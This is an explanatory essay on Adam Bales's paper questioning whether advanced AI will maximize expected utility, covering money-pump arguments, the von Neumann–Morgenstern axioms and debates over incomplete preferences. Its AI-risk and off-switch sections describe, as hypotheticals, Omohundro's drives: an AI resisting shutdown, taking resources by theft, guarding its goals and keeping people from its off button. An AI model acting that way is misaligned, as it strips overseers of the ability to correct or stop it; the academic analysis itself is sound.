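# Adam Bales's "Will AI Avoid Exploitation?" and the argument that advanced AI will maximize expected utility

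## What is the argument that advanced AI will maximize expected utility?

Adam Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) is a philosophy paper about predicting the behaviour of AI systems that had not yet been built. Bales, then at the University of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, examines an argument that had circulated among people worried about AI since about 2007. According to this argument, an agent that does not decide by maximizing expected utility (roughly, the average value of an act's results, weighted by their likelihood) will accept some series of trades that guarantees it a loss. A highly capable AI is unlikely to be so easy to exploit, so it will behave like an expected utility maximizer. Bales calls this the EU argument and concludes that it fails because each of the three premises it needs is false or unsupported, though each failure suggests a more modest claim that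 may be true.

*Philosophical Studies* accepted Bales's paper in July 2023 and published it online that August, in a special issue on AI safety. The Global Priorities Institute's version, Working Paper 16-2023, is dated December 2023.

The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Bales defines as AI that can do creative, scientific, economic, political and military thinking at least roughly as well as a human. Bales cited, with some distrust, forecasts that put even odds on human-level AI around 2060. Those forecasts are now out of date. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of more recent predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that even AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred.

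### Expected utility

A bet that pays £10 if a fair coin lands heads and costs £4 if it lands tails has an expected monetary value of £3. This is the sum of the payoffs, each weighted by its probability: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.

Money is a poor measure of what people care about, though, and objective chances are usually unknown. Expected utility theory replaces the pounds with utilities, numbers that represent how desirable the agent finds each outcome, and replaces the chances with credences, the agent's own degrees of belief. Suppose the £4 is your bus fare home. Winning £10 might be worth 5 units of utility to you, losing the fare −8, and declining the bet 0. The expected utility of betting is then 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−8) = −1.5, and you do better to decline, even though the bet makes money on average. In general, the expected utility of an act *a* is

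EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*ₐ), summed over every possible state of the world *s*,

where Cr(*s*) is the agent's credence that the world is in state *s*, *s*ₐ is the outcome of doing *a* in that state, and U is the agent's utility function. An agent maximizes expected utility when it picks the act with the highest total.

The prediction that an AGI will maximize expected utility has two readings. On the first, the system contains an explicit utility function and explicit credences, and calculates with them. On the second, it only acts *as if* it did, meaning that some utility function and credence function would fit its choices, whatever goes on inside. Bales addresses the weaker, as-if reading, since the internal workings make no difference to predicting what the system will do.

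Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who did much to develop the argument, illustrates it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) with an imaginary hospital administrator named Robert, who has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If Robert succeeds, his decisions will fit some dollar price per life. He will fund every option that saves lives for less than that price and reject every option that costs more, leaving aside options too large for the remaining budget. Robert need not have any such price in mind, and may find the idea repugnant. If he accepts every option below $500,000 a life and rejects every option above $600,000, with nothing on offer in between, any price between those figures describes his behaviour equally well.

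### The four axioms and the representation theorem

The mathematical part of the argument is a representation theorem, according to which any agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the classic one in the 1940s.

The theorem is about preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a probability distribution over possible outcomes. Leaving your umbrella at home, for instance, might be a prospect with probability 0.2 of staying dry and 0.8 of getting wet. Write A ≻ B when the agent strictly prefers A to B, and A ≽ B when it either prefers A or is indifferent. Bales reads these behaviourally, as facts about what the agent would choose if it had to pick between the two. Finally, *p*A + (1−*p*)C stands for a gamble that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise. The axioms are then:

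1. Completeness: whichever prospects A and B we pick, at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A holds. The agent can compare any two prospects, if only to be indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Preference works like height. If Alice is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carol, Alice is taller than Carol.
3. Independence: if A ≻ B, then *p*A + (1−*p*)C ≻ *p*B + (1−*p*)C, for every C and every *p* strictly between 0 and 1. Adding the same chance of some third thing to both sides leaves the ranking alone.
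4. Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities *p* and *q*, strictly between 0 and 1, such that *p*A + (1−*p*)C ≻ B ≻ *q*A + (1−*q*)C. A high enough chance of the best prospect makes it worth risking the worst one, and a low enough chance does not.

An everyday example of continuity is crossing a busy road to get to a better café, which means accepting a tiny risk of death for a slightly nicer coffee. Independence is the axiom that humans most famously break. In Yudkowsky's version of the Allais paradox, an experiment on choices between gambles, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with a coin flip added that cancels the prize half the time, so independence requires the same preference in both, and no utility function fits both answers.

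If an agent satisfies all four axioms, the theorem guarantees a utility function such that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. The scale is arbitrary, so multiplying every utility by 9.2 leaves the agent's choices unchanged. The theorem puts no limit on what the agent values, so a system devoted to world peace and a system devoted to winning at chess can both satisfy the axioms. It also gives no reason why a machine should satisfy them, so the EU argument uses the money pump to provide one.

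### A money pump

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent with a guaranteed loss. In Bales's example, an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, so its preferences are cyclic. Suppose it will pay a penny for each swap it prefers, and it starts with an apple and 10p. It pays a penny to swap the apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It now has an apple again, but only 7p. A trader could repeat this cycle, and a hundred rounds would cost an agent with enough money £3.

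The agent has lost by its own standards, because it prefers more money to less. We don't need to assume that apples are better than carrots. The argument also works if the swaps use up time or effort instead of money. Any consistent ranking would protect the agent, so the money pump gives no reason to give up one of the three preferences rather than another.

Bales calls an agent "exploitable" only if the structure of its preferences opens it to such a sequence of trades. This is much narrower than the everyday sense, which includes victims of fraud and threats. The fruit example also covers just one way of violating one axiom. To show that an agent that isn't exploitable maximizes expected utility, someone has to find a money pump for the other axioms too.

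### From Omohundro to Yudkowsky

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro brought this reasoning to AI. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that systems able to rewrite themselves would converge on the kind of agent that von Neumann's economics describes. In a talk that September (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, 2007), he explained why he did not use the economists' own argument. Von Neumann and those who extended his work started from conditions that a rational person ought to accept, but an AI that has evolved in some complicated way need not accept them. Omohundro thought it much stronger to argue that violating the axioms wastes resources. He therefore described violations as "vulnerabilities", meaning patterns of preference that lead an agent to use up resources for nothing it values. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo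 Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles until the fuel runs out.

Humans get by despite many vulnerabilities, so Omohundro needed to explain why AI would be different. In the same talk, he describes a male bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Natural selection would have removed this habit in a world full of shiny bumpers, but evolution only corrects mistakes in situations that actually come up. Omohundro argues that a self-improving AI would look for its own weak points ahead of time and fix every one that didn't take too many resources to fix.

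Omohundro (2007) treated completeness as the easy case. He argued in a November talk that a system might have to choose between any two outcomes, so it should be able to compare them. But a choice an agent is forced to make doesn't necessarily reflect a preference or a settled indifference.

The *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a lecture from March 2008, describes a single "expected utility theorem", on which "any agent must behave as if it maximizes the expected utility" for some utility function and some probabilities, or else be vulnerable to exploitation. This conflates two claims. A representation theorem covers only agents that obey its axioms, so showing that other agents are vulnerable to exploitation takes a separate argument. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry on a reference site that Yudkowsky wrote for, conflates the same claims. It defines coherence theorems as results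 on which an agent must be consistent in some way or pay some penalty, but its own statement of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem contains no penalty. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since argued that there are no theorems of the kind these two sources describe.

Yudkowsky's main statement of the argument is Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, from 2015. It reuses Omohundro's example of a circular trip, now with taxis at $50 a ride and a loss of $150, but relies less on the AI rewriting itself. Programmers who see their system wasting money will fix it, and a training process that rewards good results will tend to remove the waste, even if neither the programmers nor the training process aims at rationality as such.

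Yudkowsky's conclusion from this is narrower than "advanced AI will maximize expected utility". Perfect coherence takes more computation than any real agent has, so even a very advanced AI will fall short of it. Yudkowsky predicts that humans will be unable to "specifically predict in advance any large coherence violation" in such a system. If we can foresee a mistake, the AI can too, with little effort, and a mistake big enough for us to care about does the AI enough harm to be worth removing. An AI might still go in circles in ways too subtle for anyone to spot. Yudkowsky also lists ways the prediction could fail, including inconsistencies that do no damage and systems that become powerful through brute computing force without much optimization. He also warns developers against a safety plan that assumes coherence and has no fallback.

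*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 and posted to the forum LessWrong in 2019, is a tutorial on the same ideas. Its central idea is the dominated strategy, which does worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. For example, Alice has 8 apples and an orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and an orange. However much she values oranges, she would have done better not to trade. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that nothing in the piece counts as a proof, and he concludes only that expected utility is the obvious candidate for what an advanced AI might "look to us like it possessed, at least approximately".

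### Bales's three premises

Bales turns this tradition into an argument with explicit premises, and grants in a note that Yudkowsky's own views are more nuanced. Refuting the EU argument therefore does not by itself refute the claim about what humans can foresee. Bales chooses the blunter version because he considers it the most natural way to make this family of arguments precise, so that its weak points are informative about the rest.

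The premises are:

- Exploitability: for each of the four axioms there is an argument showing that an agent who violates it will accept a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss.
- Avoidance: AGI will not be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that AGIs will behave as if maximizing expected utility helps us make practically useful predictions about what they will do.

The first two, together with the representation theorem, imply the conclusion. If an AGI violated one of the axioms, then by Exploitability some sequence of trades would leave it with a sure loss. Avoidance rules this out, so the AGI must satisfy all four axioms. By the theorem, it therefore acts as if it maximizes expected utility. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise.

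The Exploitability premise needs four separate arguments, one per axiom, and Bales finds that nobody has produced one for continuity. The case for Avoidance starts from the large amount of work that people will put into making AGI competent, and assumes that exploitable preferences interfere with competence. The derivation doesn't use Informativeness. Bales adds it because an abstract model of AGI is of little use unless it helps to predict something, and the AI researcher Rohin Shah had already objected that any behaviour maximizes some utility function.

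### Why the argument matters for AI risk

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI with harmless goals could still do harm. The standard example is a chess machine whose utility is the number of games it wins. It can't win games after being switched off, so shutdown has very low expected utility and the machine will act to prevent it. More computers and energy mean more wins, so it will try to get them, by theft if nothing in its goals counts against theft. It will also protect its utility function from alteration, because a future version with other goals would win fewer games. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and expected them in almost any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers took specific steps against them.

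The EU argument lets that reasoning apply so widely. Omohundro thought that pressure against vulnerabilities would push all systems towards the same form, whether they used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. If that is right, people can foresee some of a machine's dangers before knowing its design or purpose.

However, maximizing expected utility does not on its own make an agent seek resources or become hard to switch off. Bales suggests in a note that the agent would also need a broadly scoped utility function, one whose goals extend over long times and large areas and are not easily satisfied. An example is a function that assigns one unit of utility to every game of chess won, anywhere and at any time. An agent that wants only to win a single game this afternoon can also maximize expected utility, but it has far less use for additional resources.

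## Can every agent that breaks the axioms be exploited?

Bales rejects the Exploitability premise only because continuity lacks a money pump, and accepts that philosophers have produced pumps for the other three axioms. For those three pumps, Bales relies on Johan Gustafsson, who argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that rational preferences satisfy all four axioms. Elliott Thornley thinks that the pump for completeness fails too, which would damage the EU argument more than the lack of a pump for continuity.

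### Continuity and the penny

Gustafsson gives an example of preferences that violate continuity. Suppose you prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but you won't accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar. Call two bars A, one bar B and sudden death C. Then A ≻ B ≻ C, and B ≻ *p*A + (1−*p*)C for every *p* strictly between 0 and 1.

To build something like a money pump from this, Bales follows Gustafsson in adding an assumption. If an agent prefers A to B, there is some slightly worse version of A, written A⁻, that it still prefers to B. Here A⁻ could be two candy bars minus a penny. The assumption concerns small changes to an option and not small changes in probability, so it doesn't smuggle in the continuity axiom. The derivation is short:

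- A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B, by the added assumption.
- B ≻ *p*A + (1−*p*)C for every *p* between 0 and 1, because the agent refuses all such gambles.
- Therefore A⁻ ≻ *p*A + (1−*p*)C for every such *p*, by transitivity.

An agent that holds the gamble will therefore swap it for A⁻. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of death, which sounds sensible, but it will also pay a penny to avoid a risk of one in a trillion. An expected utility maximizer would stop paying once the risk was small enough. If death is a billion times as bad for it as losing a penny, it will pay only when the risk is greater than one in a billion.

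Bales calls this quasi-exploitation, because the agent isn't guaranteed to lose. The agent in the fruit example was certain to end up with its original apple and less money. Here the penny buys protection, and the agent is much better off for having paid if the gamble would have ended in death.

Continuity can also fail in the opposite direction, when an agent prefers any chance of A, however small, to having B for certain. Gustafsson shows that such an agent will pay a fixed price for a lottery ticket no matter how unlikely it is to win. The seller can make the chance of paying out as small as they like, but not zero.

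Some summaries nevertheless credit Gustafsson with a money pump for continuity. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, report that Gustafsson uses completeness to derive arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence, and Thornley describes Gustafsson's book in similar terms. But Gustafsson calls the argument for continuity only "almost a money-pump argument". To conclude that violating continuity is irrational, Gustafsson adds a principle against paying a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of a benefit, and concedes that this may be less plausible than the principle against sure losses. So Gustafsson and Bales agree about what the pump does. A near-pump may be enough for someone asking what rationality requires, but it isn't enough for the EU argument, whose other main premise is only that AI will avoid guaranteed losses.

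There is also reason to doubt that anyone will find a true money pump for continuity. An agent can violate continuity and still satisfy the other three axioms, in which case it ranks all its possible plans in one consistent order that doesn't change as events unfold. If it looks ahead, it can pick the best plan at the start and will never later prefer to abandon it, so it won't pay for something it could have kept for free.

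### Three possible repairs

Bales considers three ways of rescuing the argument. One is to claim that AGI will avoid quasi-exploitation as well as exploitation, but Bales is sceptical of this. An AI designed to promote wellbeing might treat suffering as bad in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It might then assign infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, and so accept some fixed loss to avoid any chance of it. It would accept this loss because of its goal, which doesn't show that it is incompetent.

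Such an AI would not be easy to cheat, either. If a swindler promised it infinite value in return for £100, it would probably refuse, because giving £100 to a probable liar is unlikely to be the best available way to pursue infinite value.

Another option is to drop continuity and use a representation theorem that doesn't need it. Bales cites such theorems going back to 1952. They lead to lexicographic models, in which an outcome's utility is a list of numbers rather than one number. The agent compares the expected values of the first entries and looks at the second entries only to break a tie, as a dictionary orders words by first letter and then by second. For the candy lover, the first entry is survival and the second is candy.

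Bales worries that a model with fewer axioms may constrain behaviour too little to be informative. But dropping only continuity seems to make little difference. A lexicographic agent still maximizes the expected value of its first priority, and its lower priorities matter only when options tie on the first. Realistic options rarely tie exactly, so the agent would usually behave like an expected utility maximizer that cares only about the first priority. Bales's worry has more force against models that also drop completeness.

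The last repair keeps all four axioms but uses money pumps to justify only three of them. It treats the fourth, Continuity, as a simplifying assumption. Bales thinks this is worth taking seriously, as long as people using the model remember that they made the assumption. Because lexicographic agents closely resemble ordinary ones, this seems to give up the least of the three repairs.

### Pumps for agents that look ahead

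These repairs work best if there are sound pumps for the other three axioms. The simple fruit pump is not sound, since it works only on an agent that considers each trade in isolation. An agent that knows the whole series in advance will swap its apple for a banana and then stop, because it can see that further trades would leave it with an apple again and less money.

Gustafsson therefore designs pumps that work on agents with foresight. In one, the agent again prefers an apple to a carrot, a carrot to a banana and a banana to an apple. It has an apple and knows that up to three offers are coming. It can pay a penny now to keep the apple and end the trading. If it refuses, someone will offer it a carrot for the apple. If it refuses again, someone will offer it a banana.

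The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would take the banana. At the carrot offer, it would therefore effectively be choosing between a carrot and a banana, and it would take the carrot. So its choice now is between an apple minus a penny and a carrot. If it prefers apples to carrots by more than a penny, it pays the penny for an apple that it could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

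A similar pump works against the Allais preferences, which violate independence. An agent with those preferences is given a ticket that pays nothing if a coin lands tails and gives a 90% chance of $5 million if it lands heads, which amounts to a 45% chance of $5 million. The agent then learns that if the coin lands heads, it can swap the ticket for $1 million. It knows it would accept, because it prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. The ticket is now equivalent to a 50% chance of $1 million, which the agent likes less than a 45% chance of $5 million. It will therefore pay a small fee before the toss to cancel the offer, even though it could decline the offer for free.

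These pumps rely on what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on the options still reachable from there. An agent that sticks to its plans can avoid exploitation by deciding at the start to refuse every offer, and later keeping its apple even though it would rather have the banana. Gustafsson examines six versions of this strategy and rejects them all. He argues, for example, that the plan is already in the past when the banana is offered, and that having once made a plan is no reason to choose something you like less.

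That may be right about rationality, but a prediction about AI holds only if the AI actually chooses this way. *On Money Pumps*, an economics paper, presents a formal framework in which behaviour can satisfy none of the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. Bales acknowledges in a note that results about rationality might not carry over to AI, but finds it plausible that they do.

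### Completeness and preferential gaps

Thornley disagrees about completeness. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), posted under the initials EJT, he goes through the theorems that writers on AI safety had cited and finds that none implies an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless it acts as if maximizing expected utility. Leonard Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem are representation theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and contain nothing about losses. Dutch book arguments show that some agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Cox's theorem is also about degrees of belief. The complete class theorem comes closest because it concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

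Money pumps depend on assumptions about how agents choose. Thornley's case against the money pump for completeness begins with the difference between indifference and a preferential gap. Suppose you have no preference between two pots that each contain $10. If adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it, you were indifferent. But if you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg, you have a preferential gap. Completeness rules out such gaps.

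The money pump for completeness has two steps. The agent prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar, but it has a gap between the egg and the album, and another between the album and the egg minus a dollar. If it starts with the egg, its preferences allow it to swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with the egg it started with and a dollar less.

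But its preferences don't make it accept both trades, either. Thornley proposes that the agent follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, the agent will refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, since it never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album.

Thornley also offers a proof that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that the agent knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and that it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose the agent can take X now or move on to a choice between Y and Z. It will move on only if at least one of Y and Z is no worse than X. The policy could make the agent act against its preferences only if it ruled out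 Y for being worse than X and left the agent with Z, which was worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would not have moved on.

The AI researcher John Wentworth had earlier suggested that an agent with gaps in its preferences should trade only when it strictly prefers what it is offered. Under this rule, the agent keeps its dollar in the egg example, but it can also miss a free dollar. If it could swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar, it would refuse the first trade.

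Gustafsson has a stronger pump, which forces an agent with gaps into a loss. It relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that only the options still within reach matter. On this principle, taking A⁻ over B can't be a mistake, so the mistake must be giving up A, and Gustafsson builds the forced pump on this conclusion. Thornley replies that the argument supports a prediction about AI only if advanced systems ignore the options they have turned down, and an agent following the policy doesn't ignore them.

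Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so they fail without it. But his money pumps against cyclic preferences don't assume it, and neither does the pump against agents that prefer A to B but reverse that preference when the same chance of C is added to both. An agent with incomplete preferences may therefore still be fairly orderly. It acts more like a committee than like a maximizer of one utility function. The committee's members have different utility functions, and it has a definite preference only when they agree.

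### Objections to Thornley

Many readers objected to Thornley's title in the comments on his post. Several argued that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is obviously a coherence theorem and that Thornley had defined the term too narrowly. One preferred Yudkowsky's looser definition, which requires only some link between avoiding self-inflicted harm and being consistent. The objection is a fair criticism of the title, but it doesn't undermine Thornley's argument. He replied that people may use the label as they like, but the EU argument still needs a theorem linking every failure to maximize expected utility with a possible loss, and nobody had produced one.

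Another commenter challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and useful system that has incomplete preferences and isn't plainly foolish. A reply suggested a system that doesn't compare everything because doing so would take too many resources, one that copies humans' incomplete preferences, and one trained to fall back on a default action in unfamiliar situations.

A more serious objection is that Thornley's agent has complete preferences for all practical purposes. Once it has swapped the egg for the album, it consistently refuses the egg minus a dollar. To an observer, it seems to value the album more. According to this objection, decision theory is about what agents do, so it doesn't matter whether the consistency comes from a ranking or from a memory of past choices.

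Bales may have something similar in mind. Bales commented on a draft of Thornley's post, but suspects that the exploitability argument for completeness succeeds. The reason Bales gives is that he wants to model how AGI behaves, while Thornley asks whether AGI will actually decide by maximizing expected utility. Bales doesn't explain further, so the rest is inference. Most likely, Bales's behavioural definition of preference leaves little room for a gap, because an agent made to choose between the egg and the album will choose one of them.

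The contrast in purpose is less clear than Bales suggests, since Thornley's conclusion is also about whether we can represent an AI as an expected utility maximizer. Thornley can also reply that we can't use a money-pump argument to predict behaviour until we specify what the agent's preferences are about. Imagine an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If its preferences are about flavours, it is wasting money and we might expect it to change. If they are about whole sequences of trades, it may be getting exactly what it wants. In the egg and album case, if the preferences are about those items, an observer can see that no fixed ranking of them fits the agent's behaviour, because its choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar depends on what it gave up earlier.

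Wentworth and David Lorell tried to supply an actual theorem in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). They consider a world that moves from state to state without chance, and an agent that cares only about the final state. They prove that some patterns of behaviour can be optimal only if the agent values every final state equally. For example, suppose that every state can be reached from every other and the agent always stays where it is. If this is optimal, each state must be at least as good as every other, so they must all be equally good. The proof involves no trades and no adversary, so it avoids the complaint that nobody will really try to money-pump an AI.

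But the theorem doesn't settle the dispute about completeness. An agent with gaps between all the states might also stay where it is and lose nothing by its own standards. Wentworth and Lorell show that its behaviour fits no interesting utility function, but not that it has chosen a dominated strategy. They would answer that coherence concerns the preferences an agent reveals in its choices, whatever other notion of preference one might use. The theorem also leaves out uncertainty, which they consider its most important limitation, so it can't show that an agent weighs outcomes by their probabilities, as an expected utility maximizer must.

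### Incomplete preferences and the off switch

The dispute matters in practice because Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to build AI that lets people shut it down. The AI would have a gap between outcomes where someone presses its off button and outcomes where nobody does, so a small advantage on one side would not give it a reason to influence the button. If it were merely indifferent, any small advantage would give it such a reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a similar use for incomplete preferences in general-purpose assistants, because an assistant with one utility function covering all its tasks would have a reason to steer its user towards requests that are easier to satisfy.

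None of this will help if capable systems tend to lose the gaps in their preferences. Wentworth and Lorell argued that such gaps lead agents into dominated strategies, and Petersen tried to refute this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen's agent picks any acceptable plan that wasn't previously worse than another acceptable plan. Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule and reasons backwards from later choices never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The proofs don't require transitive preferences, only that there are no cycles containing a strict preference.

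Petersen also considers the worry that such an agent would, over many choices, come to act as if its preferences were complete. A hungry and thirsty mule, for example, might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay all along. Petersen proves that if an agent encounters options it had never considered, some gaps in its preferences will remain however many choices it makes.

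A commenter on Petersen's post objected that the rule just moves the problem to the beginning, because the AI picks a plan when someone turns it on and from then on acts as though its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that the AI chose the plan arbitrarily from several acceptable ones, as with the mule. That is a good reason not to attribute a hidden preference to the AI. For shutdown, though, it also matters whether an AI that has arbitrarily picked a plan in which nobody presses the button would then act to keep people away from the button.

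## Would a highly capable AI avoid being exploited?

According to the Avoidance premise, AGI will not accept a series of trades that guarantees it a loss. The EU argument would need this premise even if philosophers had a sound money pump for every axiom. A pump shows what could happen to an agent with certain preferences, but it gives no reason to think nobody will build such an agent.

### The case for Avoidance

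Bales bases the case on optimization power, the amount of work and resources that goes into making a system capable. Building AGI will probably take a lot of it. People will design better algorithms and run training processes. Developers will keep and improve the systems that work best, and those systems will attract funding. AI will also help improve AI, perhaps by generating training data or discovering better training methods.

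If exploitable preferences make a system less competent, programmers and training processes will tend to remove them, as Yudkowsky argued, because they tend to remove waste. Bales finds it unclear whether AGI would rewrite itself, as Omohundro expected. This version of the argument doesn't depend on self-rewriting, so it works even if the AI never notices its own mistakes.

Bales accepts that optimization will plausibly make AGI less exploitable. But the EU argument works only if AGI can't be exploited at all, because the representation theorem doesn't apply to an agent that breaks an axiom even occasionally.

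### Boards, governments and complicated preferences

Companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. For example, a board might have three members choosing among three options. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each member's ranking is consistent, but a majority prefers X to Y (Alice and Bob), Y to Z (Bob and Carol), and Z to X (Carol and Alice). If the board started with Y and voted on one swap at a time, it would pay to switch to X, pay again to switch to Z, and pay a third time to return to Y.

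Bales infers that this weakness either does companies little harm or has benefits that offset the harm. A board can also protect itself by refusing to reopen settled questions, much as Thornley's agent refuses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The example therefore shows that organizations can succeed despite cyclic preferences, but not that they often lose money because of them.

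Democracies have a similar problem over time. One government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. Democracies survive anyway, despite competing with other countries for economic and military power.

Bales also suggests that greater intelligence might make an agent more exploitable. Citing the psychologist Keith Stanovich, he notes that humans violate the axioms in various ways, while many other animals come close to satisfying them. One explanation is that a more intelligent agent notices more differences between outcomes and has preferences about more of them, so its preferences can be inconsistent in more ways. Ten options contain 120 sets of three that could form a cycle, and a hundred options contain 161,700. Bales calls these early arguments "handwavey". The comparison with animals is especially weak, because humans are much better than other animals at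 getting what they want, despite violating the axioms.

### What immunity is worth, and what it costs

Bales's main argument is that the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation would probably outweigh the benefits. A money pump does harm only if someone operates it, and that person would have to know the AI's preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to make the trades. For example, if an AI has cyclic preferences involving a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them.

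An agent can also lose money without an adversary, if it happens to face the wrong choices in the wrong order. But this gives developers a reason to fix only the inconsistencies that are likely to arise by chance. The case for complete immunity therefore depends on adversaries, who could search for any inconsistency.

If the money pump failed, though, an adversary could still exploit an AI through economic power, false information or threats of force. These methods work even on victims whose preferences satisfy every axiom.

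But making an AI's preferences consistent takes effort that could go into other improvements. An AI that trades shares might lose more money to competitors who understand the market better than to anyone running a money pump, in which case its developers should improve its knowledge of finance first.

Consistency also takes computation. An agent that keeps track of 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million possible states of the world to consider, and one that tracks 300 has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Calculating expected utilities over descriptions this detailed is intractable, meaning that no realistic amount of computing power is enough. Bales reports an argument from the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, the economist Peter Bossaerts and their colleagues that acting *as if* maximizing expected utility is no easier, because an agent that always chose the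 option with the highest expected utility would have somehow solved the same intractable problem.

Bales doesn't think this settles the matter. An agent can use a coarser description of the world, which makes the calculation manageable but loses detail. It can also use a shortcut that usually gives nearly the right answer, in which case expected utility theory would still model its behaviour well. This answers the claim that the theory is useless for predicting AI, but it means that real systems will only approximate the theory.

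The last problem arises when an AI helps to design its successor. Suppose the first AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the successor has transitive preferences and keeps the first two of these, it must prefer A to C. It will then spend resources to get A instead of C, even though its maker considers A worse. Bales notes that this argument assumes the maker cares which outcome occurs regardless of which system brings it about. If the successor instead inherits all three preferences, a trader could money-pump it.

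### Does the balance change as AI improves?

Bales concludes that the drawbacks plausibly outweigh the benefits, but he doesn't estimate either, and two of the paper's notes suggest that the balance could shift. In one, he concedes that with enough optimization, developers could have both consistency and other improvements, though he doubts that development will reach this ideal. In the other, he raises the possibility that AIs will exploit each other in ways that humans can't, for instance by getting hold of another system's source code. Someone with a copy of an AI could privately test thousands of offers on it before making one to the original.

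Both changes strengthen the case for Avoidance. The computation that consistency requires is a more persistent obstacle, because a more capable AI will probably use some of its extra computing power to represent the world in more detail, which makes full consistency harder again. Developers and AIs will likely remove the inconsistencies that cause large losses or take little effort to fix, and leave the rest. That is enough to reject the version of Avoidance that the EU argument needs. But it gives much less reason to expect that a very capable AI will have weaknesses people can find and exploit, so it does little to undermine Yudkowsky's narrower prediction that humans won't foresee any large violation.

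Bales reaches a similar but weaker conclusion, that optimization will push AGI towards behaving like an agent that can't be exploited, especially in situations it is likely to meet, and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk. For example, AGI might act as if it were maximizing expected utility in most of its dealings with humans, or in situations similar to its training. This conclusion leaves open how closely AGI will approximate an unexploitable agent.

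### Grace's force for coherence

The AI researcher Katja Grace had already argued that such a pressure exists in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She describes three ways incentives could make AI more consistent: the AI may change itself, its makers may change it, or more consistent systems may outcompete it. In one example, an assistant agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. If it wants its user to have both money and a good membership, it and its makers have a reason to change how it makes decisions.

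Grace goes further than Bales by arguing that this pressure also tends to make systems more goal-directed, because an agent that stops working against itself has more effect on the world. To show how much effort inconsistency wastes, Grace describes a company that goes through three chief executives with different priorities, and so might expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its main business the next. Bales uses a similar example, changing governments, to show that inconsistent institutions can survive. Both points can be true, and the disagreement is about how strong the pressure is.

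Grace doesn't claim to know whether a highly capable AI would avoid being exploited. Humans still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, though well-designed machines sometimes improve much faster than humans did. If a system has nothing like preferences, the pressure to avoid exploitation may not apply to it directly, but its makers' preferences could have a similar effect. For example, if you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, you have a reason to fix the AI.

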